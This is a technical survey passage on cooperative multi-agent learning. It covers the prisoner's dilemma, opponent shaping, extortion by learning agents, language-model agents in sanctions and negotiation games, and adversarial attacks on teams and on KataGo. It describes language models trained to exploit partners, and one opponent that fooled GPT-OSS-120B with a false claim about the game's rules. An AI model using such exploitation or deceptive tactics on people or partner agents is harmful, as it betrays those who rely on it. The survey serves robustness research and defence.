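Some partners harm a team only because they gain from it, unlike a saboteur, who wants the team to fail. This happens in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them do worse if everyone does. The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Agent 1's reward is listed first. No reward is above zero, so −1 is a good result.

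| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but this lowers the partner's payoff by 2. If both defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get if both cooperated. An agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate, so the partner defects every round and earns 0 each time, while the cooperator gets −3.

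Agents that learn from a shared reward can have this weakness. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) trains language models to play Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. One values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first which it is. They exchange messages, and then each demands a number of coins. If the demands total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both agents do best over time if the one that values the coins more always gets them all, which earns each an average of 50 per round.

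Agents trained to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards scored 49.9 when paired with each other, but only 17.5 when paired with greedy agents, which were trained on their own reward alone. The greedy agents scored 50.6 in these mixed pairs, less than 1 point above what the cooperative agents scored together, while their partners lost more than 32 points.

### Selfish or hostile

A selfish agent stops doing harm when it no longer gains from it, whereas an adversary continues. Suppose that in the example with two plans, the third agent loses 1 point by taking part in the joint plan, so it stays away if it is selfish. The loyal agents could offer to give it 2 of their 10 points once the plan succeeds.

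| What the loyal agents do | Their reward with a selfish third agent | Their reward with a hostile third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan, no payment | 0 | 0 |
| Joint plan, with payment | 8 | 0 |
| Pair plan | 6 | 6 |

The loyal agents do best by offering the payment to a selfish partner and using the pair plan against a hostile one. The payment fails completely if the partner is hostile, and the pair plan earns 2 points less than the payment if the partner is selfish. If the loyal agents don't know which they face, they should offer the payment only if the partner is more than 75% likely to be selfish.

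The max-min policy has a similar drawback in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting guarantees at least −2 against any partner, but it gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate, so the agent never gets the −1 from mutual cooperation.

### Reciprocity

Tit-for-tat, the best-known alternative to always cooperating or always defecting, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against it, a partner that always defects earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, while a partner that always cooperates earns −1 in every round. A selfish partner that would exploit an unconditional cooperator therefore does better to cooperate with tit-for-tat if its discount factor γ is above 1/2.

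Tit-for-tat also limits the damage from an adversary in this game. The worst a partner can do is defect every time, and tit-for-tat then scores only 1 point less in total than always defecting would. The loss is small because defecting both punishes the partner and protects the agent. In other tasks, the action that punishes a partner may leave the team unprotected.

Most tasks have no single action labelled "cooperate". Foerster and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Lerer and Peysakhovich that trains one cooperative and one defecting policy and switches between them according to how the partner behaves. The designers build in this reciprocity, so the agents don't discover it themselves.

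### Sanctions

Agents can also punish a selfish partner directly by giving up some of their own payoff. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* with six language-model agents, three in a cooperative Blue faction and three in a free-riding Red faction. In each of 20 rounds, agents could put money into a shared pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all six. An agent that contributed 1 therefore got back only 0.25, although the group gained 0.5 overall. Agents could also pay 0.3 to make another agent lose 1.

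A free-riding agent gains 0.75 for each unit it withholds, and punishers can cancel this gain by spending 0.225, so they can deter a selfish agent cheaply. Punishment doesn't deter an adversary that cares only about lowering the others' reward, and the adversary benefits from what they spend on it, unless losing money makes it less able to do harm.

Each faction followed a list of rules in plain English. Blue's first list told agents to contribute at least 60% of their money and punish persistent free-riders. Red's told them to contribute at most 15% and announce high contributions. Over 30 generations, a language model rewrote each faction's rules in turn, keeping versions that scored well against the other side. The score was

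0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm within the faction,

where productivity was use of the pool and harm was free-riding. Nobody could die in this game, so survival always added 0.3.

Blue's score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and Red's from 0.18 to 0.78. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Red learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment. They repeated the experiment with the pool multiplied by 1.2, 2 and 3, and both factions again ended at about 0.78. However, the score doesn't directly measure contributions, and each result comes from a single run.

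When Red's goal was changed to making Blue's score as low as possible, with the same sanctions available, Blue averaged 0.20 over the 21 valid generations. The other nine generations failed because of errors in the generated code. This supports distinguishing selfish partners from hostile ones, since the sanctions coincided with high scores for Blue only when Red was trying to raise its own score. The exact values need caution because some reported scores, such as Red's 0.823 in one generation, lie outside the range from −0.2 to 0.8 that the formula allows.

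### Attacks that need coordination

Kumar and colleagues also placed the factions on a grid, where agents gathered resources to build projects and could attack one another without seeing which faction anyone belonged to. When Red's rules evolved only to raise Red's own score, Red mostly built its own projects, and the two factions' scores were almost uncorrelated. Selfishness alone did little harm because harming Blue earned Red nothing. The researchers therefore changed Red's goal to its own score minus Blue's, while keeping Blue's rules, which had evolved for cooperation, fixed.

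In the basic version, any attack succeeded 25% of the time. In a variant, a lone attack succeeded only 5% of the time, but one with an ally next to the target succeeded 60% of the time. Red trailed Blue by an average of 0.27 in the basic version and 0.66 in the variant. Kumar and colleagues suggest that requiring coordination for harmful actions is a practical defence, because Red rarely managed to get several agents to the same target.

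The detailed results support this less well. In the seven generations for which Kumar and colleagues list scores for both versions, Blue averaged 0.64 in the basic version and 0.56 in the variant, so Blue was no better off. Red's lead fell because Red's score dropped sharply. Designers who want to protect a team would need to look at that team's score rather than the gap between the teams.

The evolved attackers were also weak. Blue's rules had survived 30 generations of evolved attacks, but a hand-written script of about 20 lines, which moved to the nearest non-ally and attacked, eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8. The researchers don't report testing the script in the variant, where it might have done badly because it doesn't coordinate.

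### Shaping how a partner learns

Tit-for-tat and sanctions give a partner reasons to behave well. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to create such reasons by accounting for how its own actions change what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their returns. The two kinds of learner adjust θ₁ to raise different quantities:

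naive learner: V₁(θ₁, θ₂)
LOLA: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step, and η is its size. A naive learner treats the partner as fixed, whereas LOLA takes into account that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 is more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates than after agent 2 defects, and let r be the difference in probability. If agent 2 doesn't itself react to agent 1's moves, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff by 2r in the next round. With a discount factor of γ, it learns to cooperate if 2γr is greater than 1. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so r must be above 0.52. A naive agent 1 has no incentive to raise r, because its update treats agent 2's behaviour as fixed. A LOLA agent's update takes into account that raising r pushes agent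 2's next learning step towards cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues ran each pairing 50 times with agents that remembered only the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant defection, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner only −1.54.

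In these tests LOLA could calculate returns exactly and knew its partner's policy. The Coin Game was a harder test, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

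LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) showed how harmful this can be in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each receives −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86, because each kept going straight to make the other swerve. *LOQA* (2024) describes one later attempt to fix these faults, Stable Opponent Shaping, which blends LOLA with a more stable update that has strong convergence guarantees.

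### From shaping to extortion

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, plans over many learning steps, whereas LOLA looks only one ahead. M-FOS treats each episode as one move in a larger game and chooses its policy for the next episode, while its partner keeps learning between episodes. It doesn't need information about how its partner learns, although in the prisoner's dilemma it had access to the partner's current policy. The table shows average rewards over 100 episodes.

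| M-FOS's partner | M-FOS | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a more demanding form of reciprocity. The learner learned in steps too small to keep up.

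The demanding form resembles extortion, in which an agent fixes the relationship between the two rewards in its own favour. Suppose an extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every one its partner gains. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner can achieve this ratio by cooperating five-sevenths of the time, averaging −0.71 while the partner averages −1.57. A selfish partner accepts this because refusing would earn it −2. M-FOS learned a policy close to extortion and also averaged −0.71 against a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and choose the best reply. An adversary would refuse, leaving both with −2, so extortion works only on partners that pursue their own reward.

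The results for M-FOS depend on which of two optimisers trained it, and Lu and colleagues reported the better result for each pairing. With one optimiser, the naive learner scored −2.14 against M-FOS, but M-FOS and LOLA cooperated and scored about −1.03 each. With the other, LOLA scored −2.09 and the naive learner −1.69. Neither version of M-FOS pushed both partners below the payoff for mutual defection.

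Language models can shape one another too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) built on M-FOS and on *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which simplified M-FOS. They trained two copies of a small model with 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. One copy, the shaper, updated its weights only after its partner had updated five times, and its prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96, close to the maximum, and its partner earned 0.10. Giving a naive learner a summary of earlier moves didn't have this effect.

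The same method can help a partner. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners settled for hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its partner both earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, and its partner then learned to cooperate. A shaper's effect on its partner therefore depends on the shaper's reward. The study tested only one small model choosing between two fixed words.

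An agent can still be shaped after its weights are frozen. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models against many kinds of partner. The models learned to adapt within an episode using only the episode's history, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When both agents could extort each other, they learned to cooperate. This suggests that extortion is a danger mainly when only one agent can shape the other.

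### Language models that resist exploitation

Piche and colleagues looked for a training method that would make language models cooperate without leaving them open to greedy partners. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that avoids LOLA's costly calculations. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Ordinary training makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Leaving out discounting, Advantage Alignment replaces an agent's own advantage with

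own advantage + β × (sum of own earlier advantages) × partner's advantage.

If the agent has recently done well, the second term favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the term changes sign and favours actions that hurt the partner. So the agent learns to reciprocate, and β sets how strongly it does so. The agent needs access to the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

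In Trust-and-Split, agents with 7 billion parameters gave these results, averaged over eight training runs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

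Advantage Alignment prevented nearly all the loss to greedy partners, but its agents earned less with each other than pure cooperators do, and they exploited cooperators somewhat. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents instead. Training also broke down in all three runs with a different model family, although Piche and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for it.

In a stricter test, they froze an agent and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible from it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, the opponent began to profit after about 50 training steps. In this game, rock-paper-scissors decides which player values the coins more. The opponent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and demanded less. GPT-OSS-120B was running with low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to fool. Against frozen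 Advantage Alignment agents, new opponents learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

All these opponents were selfish. None trained to lower the other agent's reward regardless of the effect on its own, so the test doesn't show how the agents would fare against an adversary.

### Whether cooperative abilities invite attack

Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a preliminary working paper, argue that the abilities that help agents cooperate also give an adversary new ways to attack. The argument has three premises:

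1. Methods for cooperation give agents something extra to rely on, such as beliefs about what others know, averages over a large group, or a test of whether others are cooperating.
2. An adversary can tamper with these, even if the agents' ordinary observations are secure.
3. Tampering can stop the agents from cooperating.

The first premise is true of the methods the researchers discuss. They tested the third premise only for beliefs, in a two-player trading game. Each player receives one of 12 items, sends one message and then requests a trade. Both earn 1 if their requests match the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. During training, the researchers changed the players' beliefs in the direction that did the most harm. Without attacks, nearly all groups had learned the best policy after 1,000 episodes. Groups under attack learned it much less often, and larger changes lowered their returns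 further.

This shows that corrupted beliefs can disrupt learning, but the changes were large. Beliefs ranged from 0 to 1, and even the smallest attack could change them by up to 0.3. The experiment didn't compare the attacks with random changes of the same size or test attacks on groups that had already finished training. It also gave the attacker direct access to the beliefs, so it assumed the second premise instead of testing it.

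Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that many small changes to individual observations can add up in an average, but they don't test this experimentally. If an attacker shifts every observation by 0.1, the average also shifts by only 0.1. The danger is that agents may trust the average too much. With 100 agents, independent errors of about 0.1 mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01 in the average. A coordinated shift doesn't cancel, so it is ten times as large as the error the agents are used to.

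They didn't test social dilemmas either, where the attack would make agents believe that others are defecting. But a calculation with tit-for-tat shows that it can work without access to an agent's internals. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and one mistakes its partner's cooperation for defection. It retaliates, the partner retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging −1.5 each per round instead of −1. If the first agent misreads its partner's move again while it is retaliating, both defect from then on and get −2. Two unconditional cooperators would have kept earning −1 despite the same false observations.

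## How robustness is measured and how far it carries over

A team's robustness score depends on what disturbs the team, how strongly, and when measurement starts. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate performance during a disturbance from performance after it. They object that MARL papers often use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. Phan and colleagues, for example, presented RADAR as a method for resilience but measured team performance while antagonists were active.

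For a fixed policy π and a disturbance u, the two definitions are:

robustness(π) = average over u of E[Σ γᵗrₜ from t = 0 | start in s₀, u active],
resilience(π) = average over u of E[Σ γᵗrₜ from t = tᵤ | start in sᵤ, u over].

s₀ is an ordinary starting state, and sᵤ is the state the disturbance has left the team in at time tᵤ. Both formulas average over disturbances rather than taking the worst case, so a team that earns 10 under twelve disturbances and 0 under a thirteenth still scores 9.2. Both also measure the reward a team earns rather than the reward it loses, so a team that falls from 100 to 60 scores higher than one that stays at 50.

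Li and colleagues give an example of each property without the other, using simulated quadrotors. In one task, two quadrotors that each had to fly to their own target were resilient but not robust. When an attack slightly altered their observations, they reached the right area but kept drifting off target. Once the attack ended, they flew to their targets normally from wherever it had left them.

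In the other task, two quadrotors share a target among obstacles. They still reached it when the obstacles were larger and more numerous, with only minor collisions, so they were fairly robust. They then started again without the extra obstacles, but unusually close to the target. One accelerated too fast and overshot, and both struggled to settle. (The paper's appendix has the headings of these two cases the wrong way round.)

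The resilience score depends partly on robustness, because a team that resists an attack well also starts its recovery from a better state. In a StarCraft battle, for example, units that die during the attack stay dead. To compare recovery alone, a tester would have to start all the teams from the same disturbed states.

### Ordinary teams under 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks in four environments, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (an algorithm related to MAPPO, for agents with different roles).

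| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Push, stack, turn and throw objects with two hands |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Fly in formation, avoid obstacles and swap places |
| Traffic | 3 | Time the signals in a 5 × 5 grid, or keep a line of vehicles together |
| Power networks | 3 | Keep the voltage within limits, with 6, 22 or 38 agents |

All the tasks run in simulators, though policies for the hands and quadrotors can transfer to physical robots, and the power networks use real data. Li and colleagues left out the one traffic task modelled on a real city, Monaco, because its agents differ in what they can observe and do.

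Six of the disturbances alter observations and six alter actions. Each is random, greedy (whatever looks most harmful at that moment) or learned, and affects either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. Changes to observations are limited to 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for a single agent. For actions, the same numbers are the weight of the disturbed policy in an agent's behaviour, so a single targeted agent would follow that policy about a fifth of the time. This is much milder than a hijacking, but according to the paper's appendix, a learned attacker controls its single agent all the time. The thirteenth disturbance changes features of the environment, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and its score is the worst of 50 trials.

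Li and colleagues trained 34 configurations five times on each of 18 tasks, which produced 3,060 trained teams. They scored each team once without a disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience. They count each score as an experiment, which gives a total of 82,620 experiments.

Teams that performed better without a disturbance were generally also more robust and more resilient, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. Li and colleagues compared the strength of the link with how much each disturbance reduced performance and found a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

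Part of the link under mild disturbances follows from the definition. Suppose two teams score 90 and 70 undisturbed. If a disturbance lowers each score by between 2 and 5 points, the better team must stay ahead. If it lowers each by between 10 and 60 points, the order can reverse. Improving ordinary performance is therefore a sensible response to small errors, but ordinary performance is a poor predictor of how a team will cope with a serious attack.

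The algorithms were about equally robust overall but had different weaknesses. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to altered observations. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their central critic, but MADDPG also trains with central critics.

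### Robustness to one disturbance and not another

In tests by Li and colleagues, a team that kept a high reward under one kind of disturbance often did badly under another. Results correlated significantly less across observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind. They also correlated less between small disturbances to all agents and larger ones to a single agent than within either kind, though the evidence for this was weaker. The paper calls these disturbances "uncorrelated", but the tests show only that the correlations are lower.

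Li and colleagues use this result to explain why teams trained with M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for small changes to everyone else's actions, can fail when one agent's actions change a lot. They also point out that EIR-MAPPO teams, which trained with a hijacked member, remained vulnerable to altered observations.

But these correlations come from teams trained without any disturbance, and the study didn't retrain M3DDPG or EIR-MAPPO. Its data show that a team that happens to withstand one disturbance may not withstand another. A stronger test would train teams against each kind of disturbance and measure them under all the others.

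A smaller, earlier study, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022), found the same unevenness in StarCraft. It tested ordinary teams with small changes to observations and with a hijacked unit trained to make the team lose. The table shows the percentage of the 32 battles won in each test.

| Team | No attack | Altered observations | One hijacked unit |
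|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, MAPPO | 100 | 66 | 0 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, QMIX | 97 | 9 | 0 |
| 11 marines, MAPPO | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| 11 marines, QMIX | 100 | 0 | 6 |

If the researchers had tested only observations, the MAPPO team in the first row would have seemed moderately robust. The armies were equal in size, so losing one unit's help may explain much of the result in the last column, as it did for the Stalker in Lin and colleagues' study.

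Guo and colleagues also reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training. None of the resulting teams won a battle. The largest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, so the units learned to avoid fighting. Many battles ended at the time limit with most of the team still alive.

### Gains from tuning alone

Training depends on many settings that researchers choose by hand, such as network size and learning rate. In 9 of the 18 tasks, Li and colleagues found that changing a single setting had a larger effect than switching to another algorithm. They then chose the best combination of settings for each task and also applied it to ERNIE, the defence that penalises sudden changes in a policy. The table shows the average improvement over the default settings.

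| | Performance without a disturbance | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithms | 52.60% | 34.78% | 60.34% |
| ERNIE | 89.43% | 65.83% | 82.96% |

Three choices helped in most tasks. The first was letting the critic learn faster than the policies, so that the policies learn from more accurate judgements. The second was replacing ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs, with Leaky ReLU, which still responds slightly to them. The third was early stopping, which keeps the best version of a team from any point in training. The final version may not be the most robust, because robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance levels off.

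Sharing one network among all the agents, a standard choice that MAPPO's developers recommend, often lowered all three scores. In a separate check with MAPPO, sharing raised the average reward from 11.58 to 18.62 in a three-marine StarCraft battle from SMAC, but lowered it from 28,280 to 19,273 on HalfCheetah, where agents control different joints of a running robot. Settings that work on SMAC may therefore be wrong for teams whose members do different jobs.

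The size of the gains is uncertain because Li and colleagues chose settings for each task using the same scores they report. Early stopping also picks the version with the highest total of the three scores. If 34 configurations were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 5%, the best-looking configuration would appear about 10% better than it is. A fairer estimate would choose the settings on one set of disturbances and report results on another.

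This objection applies less to ERNIE's gains, because Li and colleagues chose its settings on ordinary teams. But the tasks and disturbances were the same, and the figures compare ERNIE only with an untuned version of itself, so they don't show whether a tuned ERNIE team is more robust than a tuned ordinary one.

The study also covers only policy gradient methods, since many of its tasks need continuous control. It doesn't show how settings affect QMIX and other value decomposition methods, which many of the StarCraft defences use.

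If tuning alone can raise robustness by a third, it may fully explain why one defence outperforms another, untuned defence by that much. It could also explain part of MIR3's advantage over ERNIE.

### How a weak attacker makes a defence look strong

Suppose a hijacked agent can choose from ten tactics, each of which lowers an ordinary team's reward from 10 to 2. A defence trains the team to counter nine of them, so it earns 9 against those but still earns 2 against the tenth. The attacker tries some of the tactics at random and keeps the most harmful one it finds.

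| Tactics the attacker tries | Ordinary team's reward | Defended team's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |

Neither team can guarantee a reward of more than 2, but with three tries, seven testers out of ten would miss the tenth tactic and report a reward of 9. A tester who reused an old attacker that knows only one of the nine countered tactics would also report 9, however often they repeated the test.

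The defence still has some value because an attacker with few tries usually does less harm. But the measured reward means little unless the tester also reports how hard the attacker searched.

### What a sound test needs

A tester should train a new attacker against each finished team. One attempt may not be enough, because training can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests defences for single agents against three families of learned attack, all of which are sensitive to their settings. It therefore uses 2,328 attackers for each method in each environment, whereas earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. It reports the lowest return across the three families. Testing eight methods in one environment took about 11,000 CPU-hours. For a team, the tester also has to repeat the search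 with different members hijacked.

Testing against a shared set of prepared antagonists, like that of Phan and colleagues, takes less compute than training a new attacker, and researchers can do it repeatedly during training. However, prepared antagonists can't adapt to the weaknesses of the team being tested, so they are useful alongside a new attacker but can't replace one.

The test should also include types of attack that were absent from the defence's training, such as the three that Kazari and Dán held out when they tested BATPAL, or the missing teammates in Lee, Kang and colleagues' tests of IBAL.

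Researchers should also report performance without an attack, and show how it varies as well as its average. Suppose a team wins every battle from 95% of starting positions and none from the rest. Its average win rate of 95% doesn't show that an adversary can defeat it just by influencing where the battle starts. If a test under attack happens to use more of the losing positions, researchers will also attribute defeats to the attacker that would have happened anyway.

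*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a method, DisQ, for finding starting positions from which cooperating agents fail. An episode counts as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold set from ordinary episodes, for example two standard deviations below the mean. DisQ compares the agents' estimates of the team's future reward, which should roughly agree because all the agents learn from the same reward. It selects a starting position for testing only if the estimates differ widely, for example if one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20.

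DisQ exposed more failures than random or evolutionary search alone in most of the configurations tested across four environments. It works only for agents that each estimate action values, so it suits Q-learning but not MAPPO. It can also miss disagreements that develop later in the episode, and a low reward may have causes other than poor coordination.

Evaluations also need to vary the strength of the attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attack of fixed strength may be too weak to matter, or so strong that even the best possible policy would fail. At either extreme, good and bad defences get similar scores. Results at several attack budgets, like those for ROMANCE's teams, show where a defence starts helping and where it stops helping.

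Benchmark software makes such tests easier to repeat. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for reinforcement learning, lets users combine attacks, defences and attack strengths. Its metrics include the drop in return and CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. For teams, Li and colleagues released code for testing a user's own algorithm under their disturbances in environments including SMAC, SMACv2 and the multi-particle tasks. Shared software makes results comparable, but if everyone uses the same fixed attacks, developers may design defences that stop only those attacks.

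### New attacks on defended Go programs

The most thorough test of defences against new attackers is *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which studied KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group first.

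Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training, and kept adding new ones as people found them.
- Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds.
- They trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type of network was the cause.

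They then trained new adversaries, which could query the defended program's network but couldn't see its weights. The table lists visits, which measure how much the defended program searches before each move. More visits make it stronger, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The last column gives the computing power used to train the adversary as a percentage of that used to train the defended program.

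| Defended program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
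| After nine rounds | Adversary from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The vision transformer's adversary used far more computing power than the transformer because it built on the original adversary, which had taken much longer to train than the transformer.

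The program trained for nine rounds usually won more than 95% of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. Testing it only against those adversaries would have made the defence look successful. Training also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended version won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computing power needed to train an adversary that wins. Any experiment gives only an upper limit on this amount, since someone may find an attack that needs less. They also measure how quickly the program overcomes an attack when it can search for longer. More search nearly stopped the separately trained adversary but not the one from the final round. The deployed MARL policies described so far choose actions directly from what they observe, without such a search, so they have no equivalent way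 to catch a mistake.

Go should in principle be easier to defend than a team task. An adversary can make only legal moves, both players see the whole board, and the best strategy against a worst-case opponent sacrifices nothing against a weaker one. In the example with two plans, guarding against a hostile partner reduces the reward earned with a cooperative one. Team members may also have to work out who is hostile, whereas a Go player knows from the start. If defences against known attacks fail in Go, there is little reason to trust a team's defence that has been tested only against the adversaries used in its training.

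The win rates don't carry over to teams. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could query the program as often as they liked, and the ones that beat the nine-round program took between about 1,400 and 7,300 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Someone who hijacks a drone may have neither unlimited queries nor that much computing power. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program against them. Small team tasks such as StarCraft battles need much less computing, so researchers could run many more rounds there, though nobody has shown how many would be enough.

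A defeat in Go is also easier to interpret than a lost reward in a team. The Go adversaries play so badly that amateurs can beat them, so a program that loses to one has made a mistake it could have avoided. A team can lose reward even when its loyal members make no mistakes, so testers have to compare a new attacker's success with the best result those members could have achieved, as Kazari and Dán did with their known-type teams.
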